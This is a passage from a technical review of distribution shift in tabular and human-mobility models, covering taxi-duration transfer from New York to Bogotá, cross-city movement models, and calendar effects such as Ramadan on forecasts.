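- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from the home mix of inputs to the shared mix
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], the effect of different outcomes for the same inputs
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared mix to the foreign mix

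E_S is an average over the shared mix, E_P over the home mix, and E_Q over the foreign mix. Only the middle line measures concept shift.

In an invented example, a model knows only whether a trip is local or crosses the city:

| Trip | Share at home | Share abroad | Shared mix | Error at home | Error abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Across the city | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
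| All trips | | | | 12% | 36% |

The shared mix is half and half because 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) is 0.16 for both kinds of trip. Averaging the home error rates over this mix gives 15%, three points above the home error of 12%. Switching to the foreign error rates with the same mix adds 15 points, for an error of 30%. Switching to the foreign mix of trips adds the last six points, for an error of 36%. Concept shift therefore accounts for 15 of the 24 points, or 62.5%, and covariate shift for the other nine.

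The percentage depends partly on how the shared mix is defined. Comparing the error rates over the home mix would assign 12 points to concept shift, and comparing them over the foreign mix would assign 18. Cai and colleagues found that other definitions of the shared mix made little difference to their conclusions, but a percentage near 50% could end up above or below it depending on the definition.

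With many features, researchers cannot count how often each input occurs, so they train a second model, called a domain classifier, to predict from the inputs alone which place a case came from. If both places supply equal numbers of cases, the weight of a home case is the classifier's estimate of the chance that it came from abroad. In the example, 100 home trips include 80 local ones with a weight of 0.2 and 20 longer ones with a weight of 0.8. Each group has a total weight of 16, which reproduces the half-and-half mix. The weight of a foreign case is the estimated chance that it came from home. The method needs recorded outcomes from the new place, but fewer than it would take to train a new model there.

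DISDE gives sensible answers when the cause is known. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes an employment model trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population. DISDE attributed the loss in performance to inputs the model had not seen, such as older people. When the training data included older people but over-represented the young, DISDE attributed much of the loss to the first of the three differences instead, for which reweighting may be enough.

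### What 100% means in Bogotá

Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of the best New York XGBoost model drops by 16.1 points in Bogotá, and they attribute 100% of the drop to concept shift. The accuracies given earlier imply a smaller drop of 13.5 points, probably because they are averages over ten models. Liu and colleagues report only the sum of the two covariate differences, so 100% means that this sum is about zero. Both differences may be negligible, or one may offset the other.

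A more serious doubt is whether the location features include raw coordinates. New York lies at about 41 degrees north and Bogotá at less than 5, so with raw coordinates a domain classifier can always tell the two cities apart, and the shared mix contains almost no trips to compare. The result is meaningful if the features are relative, such as the distance between pick-up and drop-off, but Liu and colleagues describe them only as location and temporal features.

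A local model may do no better even when there is a concept shift. In the invented example, the model is wrong less than half the time on both kinds of trip abroad, so reversing its prediction for either kind would make it worse. A local model with the same single input would make the same predictions, so the relative regret is zero even though concept shift causes most of the loss. Trips abroad are less predictable, and only another input, such as the speed of traffic, could help. Relative regret and DISDE therefore need to be read together. In Bogotá, a regret of 80% would be a reason to collect local trips, but if it were 11%, there would be more reason to look for a missing input.

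### How often concept shift dominates

Liu and colleagues state that concept shift accounted for most of the accuracy loss in 80% of 169 pairs of training and test populations, and that all 169 lost more than eight points. These statements conflict, because their appendix gives 169 as the number of pairs before they excluded the weaker losses. Elsewhere, they give the share among pairs with large losses as 87.2%. Their wider results do support the 80% figure. Across all 22 combinations of task and training population, 350 pairs lost more than five points, and concept shift accounted for most of the loss in 280 (80%) of them.

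These pairs provide little evidence about differences between countries, because 345 of the 350 compare populations within the United States, including Puerto Rico. The other five are taxi pairs. Which type of shift dominates also varies by task. When models trained on Californian traffic accidents predicted severity in other states, covariate shift dominated in 22 of 31 cases, and it dominated in all four comparisons between years.

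*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* later examined 7,650 pairs and again found concept shift more common, but all the pairs came from three of the same American census tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out so much, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what is needed to label it. If they are right, concept shift should also be common in phone sensing, where the inputs leave out much of a person's situation.

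### When home accuracy stops being a guide

Earlier studies of image recognition found that models with higher accuracy at home also had higher accuracy elsewhere, with the scores lying close to a straight line. Where this pattern, called accuracy-on-the-line, holds, developers can choose the best model at home and expect it to be the best abroad. Liu and colleagues tested it with 22 methods and up to 200 settings of each. For each of seven moves, the table gives the R², the share of the variation in accuracy at the destination that a straight line based on home accuracy explains.

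| Move and prediction | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger to older Californians, income (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| New York State 2010 to 2017, public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| California to Oregon, accident severity | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana, public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii, change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
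| California to Puerto Rico, income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| New York City to Bogotá, trip duration | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

Home accuracy predicts accuracy after the move well in the two moves where covariate shift dominates, and much less well in the other five. The relationship doesn't weaken steadily as the share of concept shift grows, since the taxi move has the largest share and also the highest R² of those five. Some of the correlation in the taxi move probably comes from badly tuned models that fail in both cities. Among the six methods compared earlier, the support vector machine had the lowest accuracy in New York and the highest in Bogotá.

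Another method adjusts a trained model's decisions separately for each hour of the day so that error rates are similar at all hours. It scored 84.1% in New York, only slightly below plain XGBoost, but 54.3% in Bogotá, which shows how misleading a score from the training city can be. The adjustments probably fitted New York's daily rhythm but not Bogotá's, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

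*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) gives more support for using home accuracy to predict accuracy elsewhere. Across its 15 tasks, models that did better at home generally did better elsewhere too. But pooling tasks can produce this trend by itself, because models tend to score high in both places on an easy task. A developer choosing between models for one task needs to know whether the trend holds within that task.

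### Finding the worst inputs and choosing a remedy

A developer who finds a large concept shift still has to learn which inputs it affects. Liu and colleagues train one model on home outcomes and another on foreign outcomes, weighting both towards the shared mix. They then fit a shallow decision tree to predict how much the two models' predictions differ on each case. The tree's branches describe the worst-affected groups in a few readable rules.

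They tried this on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, trained in California and used in Puerto Rico. The largest disagreements were about college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. Selecting cases this way saves labelling effort, but it requires some local outcomes first.

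The researchers also guessed that language was a missing input, because these jobs depend on communication and most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. Adding a measure of English proficiency cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same measure made no significant difference in South Dakota, so an input that helps in one destination may not help in another.

The improvement is weaker evidence about language than it seems, because any input that made the model predict low incomes more often in Puerto Rico would have raised its score. In the Puerto Rican data, 89.4% of people earn less than $50,000, compared with 58.9% in California. Predicting a low income for everyone in Puerto Rico would therefore be more accurate than the model with English proficiency, which scored 79.7%. The Californian model may have learned that people with little English earn less and applied this to an island where wages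 are low for other reasons.

Each of the three differences in DISDE suggests a different remedy. If the loss comes from familiar but difficult inputs becoming more common, developers can reweight the home data. If it comes from inputs that rarely occurred at home, they need to collect and label examples of those. If it comes from concept shift, they need either to add a missing input that makes outcomes comparable again or to collect new local labels. For example, an employment model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61% when it moved from West Virginia to Maryland, and Namkoong traces a concept shift between the two states to the model's lack of information about education. If nobody can identify the missing input, some local labels may still help. Zeng and colleagues found that even a small number of cases from the new population could make a significant difference.

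### Which sensors reveal the country

*Keep Sensors in Check* (Nanchen, Meegahapola and Droz, 2023) took a different approach to the phone data from eight countries, using 689 participants and 12 activities. The researchers first tried to infer the country from one type of sensor at a time and were right 65% of the time on average. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time if each country supplied the same amount of data. But Italy and Mongolia supplied most of the reports in the mood study, which used data from the same project. Unless the researchers balanced the sample, always naming the largest country could do much better than 12.5%.

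Their country classifier resembles the domain classifier in DISDE, and its success shows only that the inputs differ between countries. For example, data from a sensor might be enough to identify that a phone is in Mongolia without affecting how well a model distinguishes walking from sleeping.

Nanchen and colleagues therefore propose two diversity scores, which measure how far a country stands out in its sensor data and in its activities. Many activities distinguished countries, but among the sensors only app usage and location did. This can help developers decide what to check first, because a model that relies on motion sensors may lose less accuracy in a new country than one that relies on which apps people open. Unlike DISDE, though, the scores don't divide a loss of accuracy between causes. A score based on inputs alone or outcomes alone also can't detect a change in the link between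 them, such as when the weekend falls on different days.

### Traffic, meters or customs

Neither method explains why Bogotá's trips differ. Drivers there may follow different customs, but congestion, road layout or the weather could also make the same journey take longer. None of these is among the seven features, so DISDE would count all of them as concept shift.

The Bogotá records may be part of the problem. The trips come from EC Taximeter, a phone app that passengers use to check fares, according to the original data description reproduced in Baselight's *Taxi Routes Of Mexico City, Quito And More*. The app's makers warn that many users forget to switch it off at the end of a ride, which makes a short trip look long. If this happened on about one in seven of the trips that the New York model had correctly expected to be short, it would account for the whole 13.5-point drop. Liu and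 colleagues removed some extreme values, but that would not catch a passenger who switched the app off twenty minutes late. The app's users are also not typical passengers. Its makers built it after being overcharged in Quito and recommend it to travellers, and a driver who takes a stranger the long way round makes the trip longer.

The New York model did about equally badly in Mexico City, Quito and Bogotá, averaging 72.5% with a standard deviation of one point. The records for all three cities come from the same app, while New York's come from a different source, so the app could explain the similar results as easily as anything else the cities have in common.

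If the local XGBoost score is right, forgotten meters cannot explain all of the error, because a model has little chance of predicting who will forget, yet the local version avoided almost half of the imported one's mistakes. Researchers could look for the cause by applying the decision-tree method to the taxi data. Liu and colleagues used it only on the income data. Forgotten meters should affect trips at all hours, whereas congestion should produce the largest disagreements at busy times. Researchers could also add local traffic speeds to the inputs and see how much of the concept shift disappears. Evidence that traffic was the cause would not rule out culture, because the hours at which people work, eat and go home affect when the roads are full.

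## Movement models carried from one city to another

The New York taxi model was trained on trips in one city and did badly in three others. Much research on human movement suggests that such failures are avoidable, because people in very different places follow the same few patterns of movement. If so, a developer could learn those patterns from cities with plenty of data and apply them in cities with little.

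### Exploring and returning

The best-known proposal is the exploration and preferential return model, or EPR. Earlier models treated a person as a random walker. *Human Mobility* (2017), a review of the field, points out that such a walker drifts ever further from the starting point, whereas people go home. Song and colleagues therefore gave each move two possible forms. For someone who has already visited S different places, the chances are:

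P(new place) = ρ × S^(−γ)

P(return to a known place) = 1 − ρ × S^(−γ)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a person explores, and γ sets how quickly exploring declines as the person gets to know more places. With ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.22, someone who knows 10 places tries a new one on 36% of moves, and someone who knows 100 does so on 22%. On the other moves, the person returns to known places in proportion to past visits, so if 60% of those visits were to home, 60% of returns are to home.

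The model predicts that a person makes S^γ / ρ moves on average between one new place and the next, and that visits fall off steeply from the person's favourite place to the second, the third and so on. The two formulas contain no hour, weekday or type of place, so they could hold in cities with entirely different customs but cannot predict when people go out or what for.

### A small stock of days

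Schneider and colleagues (2013), in *Unravelling daily human mobility motifs*, looked for regularity within a single day by drawing each person's day as a network, with a dot for every place and an arrow for every trip. Just 17 networks described up to 90% of people in surveys and phone records from Paris and Chicago. One of the simplest is a trip from home to one other place and back. The network is the same whether that place is an office or a mosque, and whether the trip starts in the morning or at night.

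In *IBAD*, Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026) added the hours and activities back, using a technique that finds recurring themes in documents. They treated each day as a document and each combination of time slot and activity as a word. They extracted six daily templates from the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, in which Americans reported a day's trips. One is a working day that starts around 8:00 and ends near 17:00, another is a school day, and a third is an afternoon of recreation and visits that they associate with weekends. They report that templates learned separately from a second dataset matched these.

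The researchers fixed the number of templates at six in advance, so that number is not a finding. Their result also depends more on local custom than Schneider and colleagues' does, because a country could share all 17 networks with the United States and still have no working day that ends at 17:00.

### UniMob and five Chinese cities

*All Cities are Equal* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UniMob, which generates artificial movement records for cities that have few real ones. A language model first plans a trip by predicting the next arrival time and the mix of shops, offices and other places at the destination. A second component describes every city's districts in the same terms, based on their mix of places. A third generates movements in those terms, and a small decoder maps them back to a particular city's districts.

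To score the result, the researchers compare the artificial records with real ones using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Here p and q are the two distributions, and KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p(x) × log(p(x) / m(x)) over all outcomes x. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. For example, the divergence between a 60–40 split and a 55–45 split is about 0.002, and between a 60–40 split and a 34–66 split it is about 0.05.

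The tests used private-car records from Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Changsha, and phone records from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each city with car records, the table gives the divergence when UniMob trained on all of that city's data and when it trained on data from the other two.

| City | Training data | Trip distance | Range of movement | Number of different places | Most-visited districts |
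|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changsha | own data included | 0.0637 | 0.0284 | 0.0505 | 0.0030 |
| Changsha | other cities | 0.0726 | 0.0305 | 0.0513 | 0.0032 |
| Shenzhen | own data included | 0.0650 | 0.0451 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |
| Shenzhen | other cities | 0.0788 | 0.0607 | 0.0042 | 0.0047 |
| Guangzhou | own data included | 0.0672 | 0.0456 | 0.0451 | 0.0014 |
| Guangzhou | other cities | 0.0736 | 0.0578 | 0.0509 | 0.0073 |

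Distances and the number of places transferred well, with divergence rising by at most 21%. The ranking of districts transferred less reliably. Its divergence barely changed in Changsha but became five times as large in Guangzhou, though it remained small. The researchers call the second condition "zero-shot", meaning without examples from the new city, but they trained the decoder on some of that city's records. A city with no records therefore could not use UniMob in this form.

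UniMob also plans arrival times, but none of the published measures check them. A version that had everyone arrive at work three hours late could score just as well. All five cities are also in one country, with the same public holidays and working week, so the tests would show little about timing even if they measured it.

The older formula, EPR, did poorly in the same experiments, even in a version that takes population density into account. For the number of different places people visited, its divergence from the real records was between 0.21 and 0.48 in all six tests. Part of the reason may be that the records capture only some of a person's visits, since they cover between a week and a month of car trips or phone positions. But the result suggests that a model trained on Chinese cities transferred well between them, while the universal rule did not.

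### ActivityEditor and four American states

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActivityEditor* that although cities differ, the link between who people are and what they intend to do stays the same. Their system receives a profile with 12 features, such as age, job and working hours. One language model drafts a full day for that person, and a second corrects it, for example by removing overlapping activities or shortening an implausibly long school run. The second model learned first from real diaries, then from automatic rewards for producing days that were physically possible and resembled the real ones.

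Yang and colleagues took all their data from four states in the 2017 American travel survey. A system trained in California chose the right activity for 76.1% of quarter-hours in California, 76.8% in Arizona, 74.3% in Oklahoma and 73.6% in Georgia. Systems trained and tested in the same state scored 78.0% in Arizona but only 65.9% in Oklahoma and 65.5% in Georgia. As with the Italian phone model in Denmark, a model trained on a large sample from elsewhere could outperform one trained on local data. The researchers blame overfitting to very small samples in Oklahoma and Georgia. That can't be the whole explanation, because Georgia supplied more than three times as many records of time at home as Arizona.

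These accuracies are also less impressive than they look. *MobiFuse* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites American time-use figures in which every listed group spends between 55% and 72% of the day at home. A schedule that kept everyone at home all day would therefore get most quarter-hours right.

To support the claim of a constant link, Yang and colleagues show that the mix of activities, the number per day and their durations are similar across the four states. This is evidence about P(y), how common each activity is, but the claim concerns P(y | x), what people with a given profile do. In the invented example of the shifted weekend, the two countries had the same share of people at work but still needed different predictions. The transfer scores are better evidence, because the system had to match activities to profiles and hours. They show that the link is fairly stable among four states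 with the same federal holidays and Saturday-Sunday weekend.

### A law that fits the population and misfits its members

Napoli, Karsai and Moro tested EPR on individuals in *One rule does not fit all* (PNAS Nexus, August 2026). Their 2024 preprint describes the data, which cover 1.5 million phone users in 11 American metropolitan areas between October 2016 and March 2017. The main analysis follows 51,648 people in and around Boston. Each person has their own ρ, calculated from the number of different places they visited, while γ is 0.22 for everyone.

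Averaged over these people, both predictions fit well, but that can reveal little about any one of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that four people each find four new places in 16 moves. Leaving aside the slow growth with S, EPR predicts a gap of four moves before each new place. Each person actually has three gaps of one move and one gap of 13, with the long gap coming first for one person, second for the next, and so on. The average gap at every stage is (13 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 4, so the model fits the group perfectly even though nobody ever has a gap of four.

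Napoli and colleagues measure such misfits by dividing the difference between the actual and predicted gaps by their sum, then averaging the result for each person. A perfect fit scores 0, and everyone in the example scores 0.58. Because moves in EPR are random, even people who followed the model exactly would deviate somewhat, so the researchers simulated such people for comparison. Real people deviated more, especially at the extremes. Those who deviated more from one prediction also tended to deviate more from the other, with a correlation of 0.75.

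People explore in bursts. They may visit a museum, a coffee shop and several stores for the first time in one afternoon, then keep to their routine for weeks. They also return to the same home, workplace or station several times in a row, whereas the EPR model bases return visits only on how often they have been to a place, not how recently. Among people with the same overall tendency to explore, the model fitted those who explored in bursts less well.

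Income was the strongest socioeconomic predictor of how poorly the model fit, and the model was less accurate in dense urban areas. Napoli and colleagues warn that planners who rely on it may represent vulnerable groups poorly. Their data cannot show that income itself changes how people explore, because income is correlated with car ownership, working hours and distance to shops.

The study offers no direct evidence about other countries. But the average in Boston did not describe many Bostonians, which weakens a common argument for universality, that people in several cities must behave alike if the same curve fits the average in each. EPR could also lose accuracy in a city with more people of the kind it fits badly, even if each kind of person behaved the same there as in Boston.

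### Adapting an American model to Los Angeles

MobiFuse starts with a model of complete days from the American travel survey and uses phone locations to adjust it to a new place. Ma and colleagues justify this partly by citing Schneider and colleagues as evidence that over 90% of human activities share a common structure between regions. That overstates the earlier result, which concerned the shape of people's trips, not their activities.

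Phone records have gaps, and they show where a phone stopped but not why. A language model therefore sorts nearby places into 15 activities, such as work, meals out and worship. A statistical rule then picks the most likely activity for each stop, based on those places and the time the stop began. This rule could build foreign habits into the labels before any adaptation starts. If it relies on American mealtimes, it may label a stop beside a restaurant as a meal at noon but as something else at four in the afternoon.

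The base model divides a day into 96 quarter-hours and learns to fill in missing ones, practising on survey days with up to 70% of the day hidden. Adaptation then proceeds in rounds:

1. The model fills the gaps in the local phone records, which produces complete but partly invented days.
2. A new version trains on those days. Real observations count for more than invented ones, and a fifth of the previous round's data stays in the mix.
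3. The new version fills the original gaps again. The researchers compare the result with the raw phone records and stop when the divergence no longer falls.

The table gives the divergence from local phone records in both places where they tried this.

| Stage | Los Angeles, activity type | Los Angeles, start time | Egypt, activity type | Egypt, start time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American survey, unadapted | 0.0508 | 0.0289 | 0.0255 | 0.0637 |
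| Round 1 | 0.0116 | 0.0014 | 0.0055 | 0.0052 |
| Round 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 0.0038 | 0.0035 |
| Round 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0008 | 0.0039 | 0.0025 |
| Round 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 | 0.0027 | 0.0034 |
| Round 5 | 0.0046 | 0.0024 | 0.0043 | 0.0042 |
| Round 6 | 0.0077 | 0.0048 | 0.0029 | 0.0049 |

In Los Angeles, the divergence for activity type fell from 0.0508 to 0.0022 by the third round, then more than tripled by the sixth. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to a known problem in which models trained on their own output gradually lose rare activities. This is a particular danger when a model moves between cultures, because an activity that was rare in the original survey may be important in the new country.

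The low divergence in the middle rounds does not prove that the invented hours are right, because the researchers score each version against the same records whose gaps it fills, and much of its output comes from those records. If people tend to switch off their phones during a particular activity, both the records and the completed days will contain too little of it, and the divergence will still be low.

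In a separate check for Los Angeles, the researchers simulated the traffic that a million artificial residents would cause and compared it with road sensor data from the I-405 motorway. The simulated traffic volume was off by 5.85% in one direction and 9.32% in the other, and speed was off by less than 5%. These are good results, but road sensors don't record whether people are driving to work or to church.

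### Egypt without an answer key

The Egyptian trial used 479,526 samples of phone data. Before adaptation, the American survey was about twice as far from Egyptian start times as from those in Los Angeles (0.0637 against 0.0289), but for activity type it was closer to Egypt (0.0255) than to Los Angeles (0.0508). The activity result probably reflects, in part, how the language model labelled places in each country or which stops the phones recorded, since it seems unlikely that Egyptians divide their days more like the average American than Angelenos do.

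After adapting the model to the phone data, Ma and colleagues adjusted it to match an Egyptian time-use survey on how long each of six age and sex groups spent on each activity. The phone data did not include phone owners' age or sex, so the researchers assigned these to match the national population. They compared the model's output with the survey targets and found divergences between 0.0054 and 0.0302, which they take as strong agreement.

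Nobody tested the Egyptian results against independent data. The phone records and the time-use survey had both shaped the model, and the trial included no traffic counts or separate travel diaries. The agreement with the targets is also looser than the divergences suggest. Young women spend about 3 minutes a day buying goods in the survey but 53 in the model's output, and elderly women spend 47 minutes visiting friends in the survey but 107 in the output. Even a divergence as small as 0.005 could mean that the model has completely dropped an activity that fills 1% of the day, about a quarter of an hour.

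One of the targets looks doubtful too. In the survey figures, middle-aged women work an average of 199 minutes a day, but Ma and colleagues cite a United Nations employment rate of 18% for women. If only those women worked, they would have to average more than 18 hours a day. The employment rate may well be higher in middle age, but it would have to exceed 40% to bring the working day down to eight hours. The survey may count unpaid work, or the researchers may have put some housework under "work" when they converted the survey's categories into their own.

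The researchers' reading of the results also deserves caution, because an expectation about a culture can easily be mistaken for a finding when there is nothing independent to check it against. They report that recreation is less frequent in Egypt and call this consistent with a conservative culture. But their own tables show more daily recreation time in Egypt than in Los Angeles for five of the six groups, all except young men, in both the surveys and the model's output. Egyptians might take part in recreation less often but for longer, though the researchers give no figures to show this. They also give no figures for the peaks in religious activity they report at prayer times.

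### Cities with data and cities without

Egypt's position is common. Wongso, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Massive-STEPS*, reviewed studies that predict which place a person will visit next. Most of the studies that named a city used New York or Tokyo. Their data usually came from a single set of 2012 and 2013 records from Foursquare, an app whose users "check in" to announce where they are. A larger collection covers 415 cities in 77 countries, but an earlier audit flagged about 44% of its check-ins as erroneous, with some users appearing to travel between venues faster than sound.

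Massive-STEPS is a cleaner collection from 15 cities, with check-ins from 2012–13 and 2017–18. It includes places that researchers had neglected, such as Kuwait City, Petaling Jaya in Malaysia and four cities in Indonesia. It has no city in Africa, as Wongso and colleagues acknowledge, and none in South Asia. Coverage is uneven, with 23,700 users in Istanbul and 56 in Beijing.

The researchers trained and tested 11 methods separately in each city. The best method's top five guesses included the right place 25.9% of the time in New York, 43.2% in Tokyo, 49.2% in Tangerang, near Jakarta, and 64.0% in Beijing. New York, one of the cities researchers have studied most, was the hardest of the 15. The Beijing figure means little because the test there had only 115 sequences of check-ins and 1,127 possible places, compared with more than 49,000 in New York.

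None of these differences is a loss from transfer, because every model was tested in the city where it was trained. But they show why a transferred movement model, like the taxi model, needs to be compared with one trained locally. A model trained in Tokyo could score 17 points lower in New York than in Tokyo and still do as well as any model trained in New York.

Wongso and colleagues suggest that movement in a city is harder to predict when no single kind of place dominates its map. Across the 15 cities, the evenness of the mix of places had a correlation of −0.64 with accuracy. But they tested nine features of cities, and with so few cities, one of the nine may look important by chance. The mix may also reflect which visits people choose to share. If users in one city check in mainly at restaurants and users in another check in on every errand, the data will differ even if both populations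 move in the same way.

Old data can mislead in the same way as foreign data. More than a quarter of the New York places in the collection had closed by 2025. When the researchers gave language models check-in histories and asked them to predict the next place, the models were generally less accurate for 2017–18 than for 2012–13 in the same cities, although some of the later samples were tiny.

In another test, the researchers asked five language models whether a sequence of check-ins ended on a weekday or a weekend. In Kuwait City, three of the models were right between 43% and 52% of the time when given the kinds of places visited, while simple classifiers trained on local data reached 78.5% accuracy. The models may have assumed the wrong weekend, but the result also depends on which days the researchers counted as the weekend in Kuwait, which they do not specify.

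### Distances, stops, hours and purposes

An earlier stage of the MobiFuse study offers the most direct comparison of what transfers. Ma and colleagues took the model trained on the national survey and, without adapting it, used it to fill in days from a Southern Californian dataset with 70% of each day hidden. The divergence rose only from 0.017 to 0.021 for the number of activities per day, and from 0.002 to 0.003 for their duration. It rose from 0.001 to 0.004 for start times, and from 0.001 to 0.017 for the type of activity. The model was still about right on how many things people did and for how long, but less so on when they did them and what they were.

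The jump in activity type is partly an artefact, because the Californian data come from a planning model that largely leaves out childcare, visits to the doctor and religious activities. The start times are more informative. Between the national and Californian data, they differed by 0.021 to 0.024 for work, school and time at home, by 0.036 for exercise and by 0.054 for shopping. Employers and schools set similar hours across the country, while people have more freedom over when they shop.

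Together with UniMob's results, this supports a limited form of universality. The number and duration of activities transfer well between cities in the United States, and the distances people travel and the number of places they visit transfer well between cities in China. None of these studies tested whether these quantities also transfer between countries. Ma and colleagues left the number and duration of activities out of their comparisons with phone data in both Egypt and Los Angeles, because incomplete records make these measures unreliable.

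The evidence on timing is slight, but the larger gap in Egypt than in Los Angeles probably reflects real differences in when people do things. Surveys and phones record time differently, since people round their survey answers to the hour and forget early trips. This widens the gap in both places, but should do so by a similar amount. The evidence on purpose is weaker, because the Egyptian gap was the smaller one and depends on how well a language model guessed what people were doing from the names of nearby places.

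A developer could therefore reasonably borrow distances and the number of stops from a similar city, at least within the same country, but should collect data locally on what time people do things. Time-use surveys are a promising source, because many countries conduct them and participants normally write down when they did each activity. Ma and colleagues used the Egyptian survey only for the total time spent on each activity. If it also recorded clock times, they could compare these with the start times in the model's output, which would provide the independent check that the Egyptian trial lacked.

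## Weekends, Ramadan and other calendars

Much of the timing that movement models get wrong follows a calendar. Offices close on certain weekdays, families travel at certain festivals, and many Muslims fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan. Developers can look these dates up, so these should be among the easiest cultural errors to fix. How well the fix works depends on how the model receives the date and how closely people follow the official calendar.

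### How a model receives the date

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) describes a model with typical calendar inputs. It receives the weekday as a category and the time of year as a number that rises from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. Other models use the day of the year, from 1 to 365, or convert it to a sine and a cosine so that 31 December lies next to 1 January. Developers often add a holiday flag, which equals 1 on listed dates and 0 otherwise.

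A model given the day of the week as a category can learn the local weekend from local data, whereas a "weekend" flag has a definition of the weekend built in. *A generalised multi-factor deep learning electricity load forecasting model for wildfire-prone areas* (2023) found lower errors with eight labels, one for each day of the week plus one for holidays, than with three labels for weekdays, weekends and holidays. The eight labels would also work unchanged for a model retrained on data from Bangladesh, where, according to *Impact Analysis of COVID-19 in Bangladesh Power Sector* (2025), banks and schools close on Friday and Saturday.

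Some models receive no date at all. Time-series foundation models train on large collections of unrelated data and then forecast a new series without further training. *$t_0$* (2026) points out that most of them take a single series as their only input. They can detect a weekly rhythm from recent values, whichever day the weekend falls on, but those values give them much less evidence about a festival that comes once a year.

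### A month that moves through the year

The Islamic year has 12 lunar months and lasts about 354 days. Ramadan therefore begins about 11 days earlier each solar year and takes about 33 years to pass through all the seasons. A model given only the day of the year cannot track when Ramadan falls.

In an invented example, Ramadan lasts 30 days, starts 11 days earlier each year and lowers a daily count by 10. For each day of the year, the model predicts the average count for that day in its training years. The table gives its total error over the year. A model that ignored Ramadan would have an error of 300.

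| Training data | First year of use | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 220 | 440 | 600 |
| Two years | 330 | 520 | 600 |

After training on one year of data, the model predicts the dip on that year's dates. In its first year of use, it misses the first 11 days of Ramadan and predicts a dip on 11 ordinary days afterwards. By the third year, the predicted dip no longer overlaps with Ramadan, so the model is wrong on 60 days. Adding a second year of training data makes the predictions worse, because the model then predicts a longer, shallower dip centred even further from the actual dates of Ramadan. With 33 years of data, it would spread the effect almost evenly over the year and predict a drop of slightly less than 1 every day.

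Adding a Ramadan flag solves the problem only if Ramadan falls at different times of year in the data. In a single year of data, the flag is 1 exactly when the day-of-year input falls in a certain range, so the model may learn to attribute the dip to either. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A second year of data begins to separate the two, but only on the 22 calendar dates that fell in Ramadan in one year and not the other.

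### Ramadan in food surveys

Herteux, Räth and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data*, used such a flag for the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency. They forecast the share of households with insufficient food consumption in regions of Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen, for 60 days ahead. The figures come from daily telephone surveys that ask how often households ate different groups of food in the previous seven days.

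The researchers describe the dips around Ramadan as among the most noticeable features of the series, though they plot them only for Yemen. Surprisingly, the share of households with insufficient food falls during the fast. The survey score depends on how often people eat each type of food, so a household could skip lunch and still score higher if its evening meals were more varied. Herteux and colleagues suggest that Ramadan may affect both what people eat and how they report it. A developer who assumed that fasting meant less food would have adjusted the forecast in the wrong direction.

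Their main model receives the day of the year and a flag that equals 1 during Ramadan, including the flag's future values, since the dates are known in advance. The share starts to fall during Ramadan and takes about as long to recover afterwards, so much of the effect comes when the flag is already back at 0. Part of this delay comes from the data, because each survey covers the previous week and the researchers average the results over ten days. A simple regression on the flag would miss the recovery, but their model, a type of neural network called a reservoir computer, retains traces of earlier inputs and can in principle learn it.

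The reservoir computer beat the rival methods from about day 15 of the forecast onwards. Herteux and colleagues tested it with five sets of inputs, the smallest containing only the food-consumption series, but they report no comparison that isolates the effect of the Ramadan flag. One rival, a classical statistical model called ARIMA, used only past values of the series, without a calendar, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The test covered only one year, and only three of its 12 forecast periods, those starting in February, March and April 2023, included any of Ramadan.

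### Prophet's holiday term

Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, offers a standard way to handle dates that move. Mboko, Baldé and Ndiaye (2024), in *Mobility-based Traffic Forecasting in a Multimodal Transport System*, set out its formula before applying it to movement in Dakar:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε

Here g is the long-term trend, s is the sum of regular cycles such as the week and the year, h is the effect of holidays and ε is random error. The user lists the past and future dates of each holiday i, which form a set D_i. The holiday term is then

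h(t) = Σ k_i × 1(t ∈ D_i), with k_i ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The indicator 1(t ∈ D_i) equals 1 on the listed dates and 0 otherwise, so k_i is the amount that holiday i adds to the forecast. The normal distribution pulls each k_i towards zero unless the data provide good evidence for a larger effect.

Without the list, Prophet's yearly cycle may absorb the effect of Ramadan. Prophet builds this cycle from waves, and the shortest of the ten in Mboko and colleagues' example lasts 36.5 days. That is short enough to fit much of a month-long dip, which the model would then repeat on the same dates the next year.

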